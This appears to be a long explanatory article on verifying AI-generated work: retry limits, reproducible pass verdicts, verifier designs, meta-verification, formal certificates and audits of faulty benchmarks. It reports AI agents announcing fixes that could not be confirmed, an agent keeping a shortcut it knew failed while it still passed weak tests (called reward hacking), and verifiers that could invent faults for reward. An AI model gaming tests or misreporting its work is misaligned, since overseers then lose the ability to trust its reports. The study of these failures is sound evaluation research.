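Outside assessments are mixed. Prisma, a software company, ran a script that had exposed a memory leak in the old Zig version of Bun. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions in that version but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions in the Rust version. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* criticizes the repeated release delays and a backlog of more than 5,000 proposed changes, many of them written by AI.

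Gergely argues in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that other teams would need an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests. Sumner could let the loop run until every test passed because the tests were so demanding. With a weaker verifier, extra attempts can do harm.

### How retries lower quality

Suppose a pipeline receives 4,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. Each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 5% chance on a hard one. The verifier accepts 95% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones. When it rejects a result, the implementer tries again with the same chance of success, until the verifier accepts a result or the attempts run out.

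| Attempts allowed | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted work that is correct | Same share, for work accepted on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,045 | 290 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 1,578 | 500 | 76% | 72% |
| 3 | 1,862 | 663 | 74% | 64% |
| 4 | 2,024 | 793 | 72% | 55% |
| 5 | 2,123 | 901 | 70% | 48% |
| 10 | 2,332 | 1,237 | 65% | 34% |

When ten attempts are allowed instead of one, the number of correct results more than doubles, but the number of wrong results more than quadruples. From the fifth attempt on, most of the newly accepted work is wrong.

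Easy tasks leave the loop first, so later passes are less reliable even though the verifier doesn't get worse. After three rejections, the chance that a task is easy has fallen from 50% to about 15%. By the tenth attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and only a third of passes on hard tasks are correct.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for a single task. With *a* again standing for the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, the chance of ending up with a correct result after at most *N* attempts is:

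(*ps*/*a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)ᴺ)

The first part is the share of accepted work that is correct, and extra attempts don't change it. The second part is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. For the hard tasks, only one third of accepted work is correct, so even unlimited attempts would leave two thirds of them with a wrong answer.

A few retries are fairly safe if the verifier seldom accepts wrong work. Iyengar shows that acceptance errors can lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the average false accept rate. With three attempts and a 1% false accept rate, the loss is at most 3 percentage points. With ten attempts and a 10% rate, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

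#### Earlier and later evidence

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this problem when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones given enough attempts. They had models write programs for the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, and used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier and much larger test sets as the ground truth.

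Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to be wrong than those written by stronger models. In many cases, a weak model couldn't match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones.

The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that was accepted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. When the penalty was above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts carried no penalty of their own, and for some weak models it was zero.

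Their models are old, and their experiment gave the implementer no feedback between attempts. The pattern still matches the table, since problems that need more attempts tend to be harder. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a related point about choosing solutions to train a model on. Taking more samples on a very hard problem makes it more likely that at least one passes the verifier, whether or not it is correct.

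Iyengar's later work adds real differences in problem difficulty and several kinds of verifier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts. Using its success rate on each problem instead gave a ten-attempt figure of 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

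Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote makes a pass less trustworthy if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. Iyengar found this effect on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

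Iyengar also tested ways to choose the number of attempts, models and judges using a small sample of tasks with known answers. The choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible ones, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Probably no single retry limit suits every pipeline.

Unlike in these experiments, the implementer in a repair loop gets feedback after each rejection, and good feedback could improve its later attempts. If seeing a failing input raised the implementer's chance of solving a hard task from 5% to 20%, a pass from the verifier would be correct 70% of the time instead of 33%. But repeated optimisation against an LLM judge can also favour persuasive answers over correct ones.

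### When to stop, start again or escalate

The last column of the table can be used to set a retry limit. If a correct result is worth *B* and a wrong accepted result costs *L*, another attempt is worthwhile only if the chance that newly accepted work is correct exceeds:

*L* / (*B* + *L*)

If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%, and the pipeline in the table should stop after four attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold is 67%, and the pipeline should stop after two. At four times the harm, the threshold is 80%, so the pipeline shouldn't accept even the first pass without another check. These thresholds leave out the cost of each attempt.

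Pipelines vary widely in how many repair rounds they run. VeriMAP allows three attempts before it writes a new plan, the museum website went through at least ten rounds, and the Bun loops ran until the tests passed. The limit can be higher when a fixed check, rather than a model, decides whether the work passes.

A pipeline can often stop before it reaches the repair limit. If two repairs in a row fail the same criterion in the same way, a third probably will too. If each repair breaks something that worked before, the approach may be wrong. If the verifier rejects a result for something the criteria don't mention, the program's owner should decide whether it matters before the implementer makes another change.

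Giving up on hard tasks also frees money for the others. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that correct answers were shorter than incorrect ones in every task set it examined, and that models wrote more on tasks they rarely solved. Abandoned attempts would therefore have been among the most expensive.

Starting again can mean opening a new session while keeping the current code. This helps when the conversation has grown long or the implementer keeps returning to a failed idea. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes loops that do this on every iteration. Each new agent reads the plan, the project's rules and a progress log from files, then continues the work without memory of the previous session.

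If the approach is wrong, the implementer should restart from the original files, with the criteria and a short list of what has already failed, because a new session alone leaves the faulty code in place. If the plan or the criteria caused the failure, they need to change first. For example, no date fix could pass if, under the month-first setting, one criterion required 25/04/2026 to give 25 April and another required it to produce an error.

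A fresh start doesn't make a hard task easier, so earlier rejections should still count towards the limit. Switching to another model of similar strength may not help much either. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the same problems. A second model is useful if it succeeds on tasks where the first fails, which usually means choosing a stronger one.

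When the pipeline escalates a task, it should pass on the original request, the criteria, the best version so far and the evidence from each failed attempt. The best version isn't always the last, as Rajasekaran found with his web pages. If the third date fix meets four criteria and the fifth meets only three, the next model or person should start from the third.

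## Tying each verdict to a check that can be run again

The repair loop ends when the verifier reports that every criterion passes. Anyone who doubts that report needs a way to repeat the check behind it.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, tried to repeat such checks on AITRAP, an online platform where 19 AI agents work on problems. A coordinating agent there repairs the shared software, checks its own repairs and announces to the other agents that the repairs passed. Lei and Lei found ten announced fixes that named a specific change to the code, and compared them with the code on 12 October 2026. They couldn't confirm four of the ten in the files the announcements named.

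They applied three criteria to each fix:

| Criterion | What it requires | Fixes that met it |
|---|---|---|
| File date | The named file last changed at or after the time of the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| Code in place | The named file contains the protection that the announcement describes | 6 of 10 |
| Enough information | The announcement names a file and a type of protection, so that another agent could look for it | 8 of 10 |

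Detailed announcements were no more likely to be accurate than vague ones. Four of the eight with enough information failed the second criterion, while both of the vaguer ones met it.

The criteria can give wrong verdicts. If an agent edits a file, tests it and then announces the fix, the file was last modified before the announcement, so a real fix fails the first criterion. A false claim can pass if someone later edits the same file for another reason.

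The four failures of the second criterion also look less serious up close:

- In two cases, the code was in a different file from the one named. The agent may have edited the wrong file or only written down the wrong name, and Lei and Lei couldn't tell which.
- In one case, the code was in a file with the right name, but in a directory that their search didn't cover.
- In the last case, they later found the code in two files, including the one named in the announcement. They blame a rule that they never wrote down, and call the failure "not reproducible".

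The protective code therefore existed somewhere in all four cases, and only two announcements clearly gave the wrong place. With only ten claims, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 12% to 74%. One of the researchers operates the coordinating agent and so was checking their own system. The researchers also only read the code, which can't show whether a fix works.

The study's recheck also needed checking, which may be the study's best lesson, though an accidental one. For someone else to repeat a verdict, the record needs to include the exact rule or command, the files it covered, its output and the version of the code. Lei and Lei published a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and they point out that anyone repeating their work needs the code as it stood on 12 October. For the date fix, the record would include the call to the function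 with 31/02/2026 and the day-first setting, the hash of the changed file and the error the function returned.

### Agent-as-a-Verifier

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a verifier around records like these. It divides the work between six model roles and an ordinary program. For the date fix, it would work like this:

1. The *extractor* lists the claims in the implementer's work, such as "the function now rejects 31 February", and which claims depend on others. It ties each recorded action to the log with a hash. The final claim is that the finished work does what the task asks.
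2. The *compiler* turns each claim into required checks. For the final claim, it sees only the task and some information about the starting files. The implementer therefore can't narrow the goal to "the supplied tests pass".
3. The *critic* attacks the checks from both sides. It might object that a function could pass them and still accept 31 April, or that a check for one exact error message would reject a correct fix. If an objection still stands after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.
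4. The *oracle* proposes a way to carry out each check, such as running a test, inspecting a file or doing a calculation.
5. The *executor* runs the check and saves the evidence.
6. The *judger* audits whether the procedure was good enough and whether the executor followed it. It can order up to three reruns.
7. The program combines the results into a verdict. No model can award a pass.

The system distinguishes between evidence from the log and evidence from the finished work. If a check concerns the delivered files, a log entry showing that a test passed can't settle it. The program chooses between five verdicts:

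| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check holds, with conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every required check holds, but some of the evidence is limited, such as a careful reading of the code |
| Partial | Every check that ran holds, but the saved environment doesn't allow at least one of the others |
| Unverified | A check crashed, timed out or failed its audit, or all the evidence comes from the log |
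| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the work breaks a requirement |

The roles are less separate than this design suggests. The same model filled all six in the experiments, so the roles probably made many of the same errors. The limits on each role's tools were also mostly prompt instructions, although the roles that gathered evidence ran in a sandbox without network access.

#### Why a missing check is not a pass

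A rule that accepts work when no check has failed will also accept work that nobody checked. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a case from a project where AI agents write software and prove it correct. One agent wrote a loop to compare two sets of files but got the filenames wrong, so the loop compared nothing and found no differences. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues' program requires at least one check for every claim and can return "verified" only if every check holds.

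Counting missing checks as passes can make a pass much weaker evidence that the work is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones when its checks run, but the checks crash on one result in five, whether the result is correct or not. If the pipeline counts a crash as a pass, *s* rises from 0.95 to 0.96, while *f* rises from 0.10 to 0.28. A pass then multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 3.4 instead of 9.5. If the pipeline doesn't count crashes as passes, *s* falls to 0.76 and *f* to 0.08, so the multiplier stays at 9.5, but a fifth of the results need another check. Real crashes are probably more common on broken programs, which makes counting them as passes even riskier.

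Some systems still count a checker's unreadable verdict as "no flag". *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how requirements survive handoffs between agents, does this with an LLM checker because a real monitor that returned no verdict wouldn't stop anything, and it counts these cases separately. That is reasonable in an experiment about monitors, but a pipeline that has to decide whether to accept a change should send such cases to another checker or a person.

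#### Results

Sun and colleagues first had the system choose between finished attempts at 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts per task. All five were correct on 50 tasks and all were wrong on three, so the choice mattered only on the other 36. The system chose a correct attempt on 30 of these. LLM-as-a-Verifier, an earlier method that scores transcripts of the attempts, chose correctly on 24 with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its developers' own results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a finer scoring method correspond to about 28.

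Of 180 transcript scores on a scale from 0 to 1, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided the choice. However, part of the new system's lead could come from ties. Sun and colleagues counted a task as a success if a correct attempt was among the top-ranked ones, including ties, and attempts given one of five verdicts tie more easily than attempts with finely graded scores.

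They also connected the verifier to a working agent, which submitted claims along the way and received any counterexamples the verifier found. On two of the three benchmarks, an agent that tried to finish without a certificate had to continue, up to three times.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it | Solved only with it | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
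| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (triggering known security flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

One FrontierMath problem shows how a counterexample can help. The agent first gave the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. That answer differed from the correct one by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The verifier used algebra to refute the answer, and the agent then corrected it.

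The agent did better with the verifier but took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once with the verifier and once without it, and they didn't compare the result with that of an agent that spent the same amount of computing on its own retries. Checking a finished attempt also took tens of minutes, while producing one took about three minutes and cost two cents.

#### The six misses

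The certificates show why the system chose badly on the other 6 of the 36 tasks.

**Circular evidence** caused two misses, in which the verifier accepted a wrong result after comparing it with something the implementer had produced. In one such case, an agent had to recover data from a damaged database, and the verifier checked the recovered data against the agent's own repaired copy.

**An overly literal reading** caused two more, where the verifier refuted the only correct attempt. For example, it rejected one video-processing program for using Python's standard `sys` module because the task named only three other libraries.

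**Missing tools** caused the last two. One task needed an image-recognition model that the sandbox couldn't run. All the attempts were marked "unverified", so the system had little basis for choosing between them.

Sun and colleagues then replaced Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra on some tasks where Luna had made known mistakes. One task asked for the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a search query. Luna had accepted a wrong answer because it matched the implementer's own ranking. Terra limited its verdict to what the log and the delivered file showed, and returned "partial". But Terra accepted the circular database evidence and rejected the program that used `sys`, so the stronger model didn't fix every error about what counts as proof. An evaluator could prevent some of these errors by naming an acceptable source of evidence in each criterion, such as the original damaged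 database.

A saved counterexample can also expose a weak benchmark, as it did with an eigenvalue program that had passed its official tests.

### Which criteria a fixed check can settle

Some criteria need judgement. You can run the date function to confirm that 31/02/2026 produces an error, but no simple program can check whether the error message is helpful. Rhodes tested whether models can tell these two kinds of criteria apart.

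Rhodes had four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-70B) label 832 conditions by whether a fixed check can settle them or they need judgement. 304 of the conditions came from regulations and the rules for one AI agent, 328 were invented for testing, and 200 came from benchmarks where the right label is obvious. Rhodes measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on conditions with obvious answers, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on text from the EU's AI Act and FINRA, a US financial regulator.

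No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o wrongly called 1% of the judgement conditions in the regulations checkable, but 71% of those in the rules for an AI agent that handles credit. Rules for agents often look mechanical. For example, one forbids the agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The field is easy to read, but its value doesn't show whether the customer consented.

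More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often, but many of the new agreements were wrong. Among 71 regulatory conditions on which the models now agreed, the shared label was correct for 57.7%. Labelling all 71 as checkable would have been correct for 74.6%. Another model supplied the reference labels for the regulations, so these percentages are approximate.

#### Agreement with a judge is not enough

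One possible safeguard is to have a model write the check and then compare its verdicts with those of an LLM judge, which Rhodes tried on conditions from the AI Act. Checks that matched the judge well on one set of cases also tended to match it on new cases, with agreement rising from 30% in the lowest group to 77% in the highest. But the share of conditions that a fixed check could actually settle did not rise steadily (56%, 75%, 63%, 62% and 79%).

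Accepting only the checks that matched the judge every time left 43 conditions, 79% of them truly checkable. That figure overstates how well this rule works, because for 16 of the 43 the judge had given the same verdict in every case and was easy to match. Among the other 27, where the judge's verdicts varied, 67% were truly checkable, compared with 62% if Rhodes had accepted every condition of that type.

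A check and a judge can agree because they share a mistake, just as an implementer and a verifier can misread the same date.

#### COVER's test by intervention

Rhodes' alternative, COVER, changes the evidence and observes how the check responds. It uses agreement among the four models only to decide which conditions to try first. A model then writes a check for each condition, and COVER accepts the check only if it meets four requirements:

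- **Structure:** it does more than ask a model the original question and repeat the answer.
- **Grounding:** it reads information that the agent can't write. A check that reads `customer_consent_logged` fails, because the agent fills in that field itself.
- **Sensitivity:** its verdict changes when COVER changes a relevant value. If a rule requires a company to keep logs for 24 months, changing the storage period from 25 months to 10 should turn a pass into a fail.
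- **Invariance:** its verdict stays the same when COVER rewords the record without changing its meaning.

Anything that doesn't meet all four goes to a judge. Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 conditions, using 36 invented records of the agent's actions:

| Method | Conditions accepted | Truly checkable | Wrongly accepted | Share that is truly checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every condition | 73 | 49 | 24 | 67% |
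| Accept if all four models agree | 41 | 34 | 7 | 83% |
| COVER's test by intervention | 20 | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The test rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly called checkable. But it also accepted only half as many truly checkable conditions as agreement among the models did, so the share of accepted conditions that were truly checkable hardly improved. On the half of the data that Rhodes set aside for confirmation, COVER was right on 9 of the 10 conditions it accepted, and agreement among the models was right on 17 of 19. A set of 73 conditions from a single agent is too small to show that one method is more accurate than the other.

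A check can also meet all four requirements and still be incomplete. One of the agent's rules had three clauses, and its check covered only one. Another check relied on a model to decide whether the agent had given "restructuring advice", which hides a judgement inside a yes-or-no field. Rhodes tried to detect such fields by asking the model five times, but it usually gave the same answer each time, whether or not the condition required judgement.

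COVER is meant for systems with too many rules for people to sort. A team with five date criteria can decide for itself which ones need a judge. The team can still use the idea of intervention by running each check on a result that should pass and one that should fail.

### Checking the faults that the verifier reports

Checking most written mathematical proofs also takes judgement, because proof-checking programs only accept proofs in a formal language. A model that reviews a written proof may give it an accurate grade while citing mistakes that aren't there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* by training a second model to check the verifier's report, a step they call *meta-verification*.

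The verifier lists a proof's faults and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward in training depended mainly on how close this grade was to an expert's. If a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier could give it 0.5, invent a gap in the argument and still earn the full reward.

Experts therefore also graded the verifier's reports, and the researchers used these grades to train the meta-verifier. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the verifier's grade. A report gets 0 if none of its reported faults exist and 0.5 if only some do. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by this score, so a report with only invented faults earned nothing.

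The verifier got better at giving reasons for its grades, with the average quality of its reports rising from 0.85 to 0.96, but its accuracy at grading proofs stayed the same. Part of the gain in quality may not be real, because it was measured by the same meta-verifier that the verifier had been trained to score well with.

Meta-verification also doesn't catch faults that the verifier misses; it can only correct false alarms. Under its instructions, a report that finds no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors.

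In a pipeline, this could make a pass less trustworthy. Suppose a verifier checks 100 correct and 100 wrong results, and rejects 30 of the correct ones and 90 of the wrong ones. If a meta-verifier then overturns 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the justified rejections, the pipeline accepts 94 correct results instead of 70, and 19 wrong ones instead of 10. The share of accepted work that is correct falls from 88% to 83%. This may be a good trade if rejecting correct work wastes a lot of effort, but not if one wrong invoice date can do more harm than several extra repairs.

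The second component in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* labels each suspected error as not real, minor or substantial, and is explicitly prompted to treat a wrongful rejection as worse than a missed error. The final model in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also decides whether each suspected error is genuine or a false alarm. Its prompt describes the suspected errors as "evidence, not ground truth".

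To find errors that one review would miss, Shao and colleagues ran many. They used the results to label new proofs for training:

1. The verifier reviews a proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report of a fault several times, and a majority of these checks has to confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reports give the proof its lowest grade, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no review finds a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
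5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give figures. Repeated reviews help when a model detects a fault only some of the time, but even 64 reviews will miss a kind of fault that the model never detects.

The finished system used up to 64 reviews per proof on its hardest problems. Experts then graded its best proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam. These strong results don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

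*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses meta-verification to create training data but not when the finished system solves problems. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the meta-verifier compares the verifier's report with an expert's notes on the proof's real errors. It can therefore detect errors the verifier missed as well as ones it invented, but only for proofs that an expert has already marked.

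### Where the chain of checkers can end

A meta-verifier can make mistakes, and so can a third model that checks it. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) argues that such a chain has to end in something other than another model, because models tend to share errors. It could end in a definition, an agreed standard or a mathematical system with fixed rules for deciding what is true. The paper is mainly conceptual, but it includes small experiments.

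In one case, a system had to find every value of *a* that solved a problem. The answers were 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. A program substituted 2 into the problem, confirmed that it worked and returned a pass. The calculation was correct, but it tested whether 2 was an answer when it needed to test whether 2 was the only one. A check that solved the equation and compared the full set of answers would have found the missing 0.

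Philipp shows how far a chain can extend when mathematics is available. The project starts with *solvers*, programs that search for a solution to a set of logical conditions. Anyone can test a solution that a solver finds, but there is nothing to test when the solver reports that none exists, for example that there is no route for attacking a network.

The solver therefore has to supply a *certificate*, a list of small steps that together prove its answer. A much simpler program checks the steps without searching. AI agents write that checker and prove that it accepts only valid certificates. Isabelle, an established proof assistant, checks this proof with a small core program. In most cases, the agents also write a second, faster checker and prove it correct with a different tool.

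A *trust manifest* lists everything that nobody has proved, such as compilers and the programs that read input files. A separate agent repeats all the checks from a clean start before the project accepts any work, because an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count.

The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers that the project needed to verify 20 software packages. Philipp or the agents wrote all of the packages, so other software might be harder to cover. The checking took about as long as the original verification.

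Faulty work still passed the agents' own tests. One version of a checker met its formal specification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, because the proof didn't cover the step that printed the verdict. Another component failed four of its six independent reviews, although it passed all of its own validation each time.

Philipp also planted faults to test the safeguards. The checkers rejected all five false proofs, but the project's other tools let through all seven tests that tested nothing. After repairs, those tools caught all seven, though a new kind of empty test might still get past them.

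*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemical essay, argues that formal checking doesn't end the chain of tools that need to be trusted. It cites Ken Thompson's 1984 warning that inspecting a program isn't enough, because you also have to trust the tools used to inspect, compile and run it. Philipp's manifest supports part of this objection, since it still includes compilers and Isabelle's core. But replacing a large solver with a small checker leaves much less to trust, and a sceptic can use the manifest to find what to inspect.

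No tool in Philipp's project can confirm that a specification expresses what people want. A person reviews each specification before the agents start, and the system then stops the agents from changing it. If the specification is wrong, the agents may produce a valid proof of something people didn't want.

The third date criterion has a similar end point. The verdict rests on a saved call to the function, which anyone can repeat. The calendar is defined so that February never has 31 days. The program's owner decides whether an impossible date should produce an error instead of leaving the field blank.

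There is no such definition of a helpful error message, so a person or a model has to make the final check, and either can be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for mistakes by the human checker and counts a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a conflict. For example, *Veritas* (2026) tested a model that audits other verifiers by giving it one correct verifier and one with a planted defect. It also counted a reported defect as confirmed only after running a counterexample against the real verifier. Two test cases can reveal a useless auditor, but estimating an auditor's error rates takes a larger sample with known answers.

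## When the tests, benchmarks or proofs are themselves wrong

Like VeriMAP's checks, a test, an answer key or a formal proof can accept wrong work because it checks too little, or reject correct work because it requires something the task doesn't.

Sun and colleagues' verifier made the second error on a task that required version 1.36.8 of a software package. It rejected a correct attempt because no saved output showed the version number. The output that should have shown it was corrupted, but the record showed the program importing the package successfully. When the researchers switched to a stronger model, the verifier accepted the import as evidence and passed the attempt.

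Wrongful rejections matter more as implementers improve. Suppose a test suite rejects every wrong program and 5% of correct ones. If half of 2,000 programs are correct, the suite rejects 1,050, and about 5% of those rejections are mistakes. If 95% are correct, it rejects 195, and about half of those are mistakes.

### An eigenvalue program that passed its tests

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If *A* is the matrix, *v* the eigenvector and *λ* the eigenvalue, then *Av* = *λv*.

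One task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 asks for a program that finds the eigenvalue *λ* of largest magnitude, and its eigenvector *v*, for a matrix *A* of up to 10 × 10 numbers. The program must run faster than NumPy, Python's standard numerical library. NumPy's `allclose` function then checks that *Av* and *λv* match within a small tolerance.

In one attempt that Sun and colleagues examined, the agent wrote a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices. For a matrix with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, it found the eigenvalue *λ* by solving a quadratic equation. Whenever *b* wasn't zero, it used (*b*, *λ* − *a*) as the eigenvector. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round large numbers.

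The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that broke the shortcut. In that matrix, *a* and *b* are both about −5.4 × 10²³, *c* is about −0.53 and *d* is about 0.93. The program fails as follows:

1. The true value of *λ* differs from *a* by less than 1. Near *a*, the numbers that the computer can store are about 67 million apart, so it stores *λ* as exactly *a*.
2. The program calculates *λ* − *a* as 0. Its eigenvector is therefore (*b*, 0), which it scales to (−1, 0).
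3. *Av* is (5.44 × 10²³, 0.53), but *λv* is (5.44 × 10²³, 0). The second numbers don't match, so `allclose` returns false.

NumPy's method passes on this matrix, and so does another simple formula, (*λ* − *d*, *c*). The fault is therefore in the program, not the task.

The benchmark still gave the program full reward. Both correctness tests reset the random number generator to the same seed, so they used the same single matrix for each size from 2 to 10. The speed test generated another 100 matrices per size but only timed the program and discarded the answers.

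Checking those answers would improve the benchmark, but it might not have caught this fault. The agent had already tried 500 matrices of each size, with entries drawn from the same distribution as in the correctness tests, and found no failures. To expose the fault, the tests needed matrices that mix very large and very small numbers.

#### Was it reward hacking?

Sun and colleagues describe the program as a "reward-hacking" solution that deceived the benchmark. Reward hacking usually means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The agent's later behavior supports their description, because it left the shortcut in the program even after it ran a test with entries of very different sizes that reported a 2 × 2 failure.

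But Sun and colleagues don't show that the agent knew about the repeated seed, or that it chose the shortcut because the tests would miss the error. The task called for speed, and choosing a formula that loses precision is a common mistake in numerical programming. It seems more accurate to call this a bug that the agent had evidence of and didn't fix.

A program may break the stated condition because of an ordinary bug or because an agent looked for gaps in the tests, and the cause affects what to do next. Better tests would catch an ordinary bug. If an agent looks for gaps, the pipeline also needs to keep some tests hidden and inspect how the agent works.

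### Three benchmark audits

Faults like these are common even in benchmarks that experts have reviewed. In 2026, OpenAI audited two sets of coding tasks, and the research institute Epoch AI corrected a set of mathematics problems:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks reviewed closely | Who judged them | Tasks found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model often failed to solve | At least six software engineers per task, with another team rechecking the faults they reported | 82 |
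| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 286 that an automated filter flagged | A researcher, using reports from AI agents | 200 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | The same 286 | Five software engineers per task | 249 |
| FrontierMath | 350 | All | AI models, followed by human reviewers | 147 |

#### SWE-bench Verified

The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the fixes that each project's developers made. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, it tried to remove unfair tests by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

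OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tests remained. Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 had tests that required implementation details the task didn't specify, 26 had tests that checked for behaviour the task didn't mention, and 7 had miscellaneous faults.

One task asked for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. Another task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

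The audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. Those 82 are 59.4% of the 138 tasks that the engineers reviewed, but that rate can't be applied to the other 362, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong work, because a model would pass those easily and the tasks would seldom enter the sample.

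Unfair tests can also reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, which the task didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework the task came from. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or the exact wording of tasks.

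These problems also affect Qiu and Gill's results for Adversarial Review on the same benchmark. The agents with and without review were scored on the same tests, so the comparison is still useful, but neither score reliably estimates how many fixes were correct.

#### SWE-Bench Pro

After this audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

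The filter selected tasks for closer review based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. The AI agents, which had access to the project's code, then examined each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. The engineers worked separately and judged each task before they saw the filter's analysis.

Their totals are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks. Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although nobody gave them the closer review, so the real share could be higher. The engineers called 87% of the flagged tasks broken, but that rate doesn't apply to all 731 tasks because the filter had picked out the suspicious ones.

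Unlike the first audit, this one reported tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The agents may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out, or the engineers may have applied a stricter standard. Models can also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found models taking solutions from the projects' histories.

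OpenAI benefits from showing that faulty tests caused some of its models' failures. But anyone can check its published examples from SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks and tests are public.

#### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and checked FrontierMath's problems, most of which are private. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flagged errors were real, but waited for people to review them before publishing new scores.

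The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The changes affected 42% of the original 350 problems, and 19 of the 50 hardest.

This percentage does apply to the whole set, because the review covered all of it. It is higher than the share flagged in May, perhaps because Epoch also corrected less serious errors. The release notes don't include the number of people who reviewed each problem.

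#### What to do with a suspect test

When a verifier and a test disagree, the pipeline shouldn't assume the test is right. In the eigenvalue case, anyone can run the program on the verifier's matrix and see the program fail. If a test rejects work that seems correct, someone should look for the part of the request that supports what the test requires.

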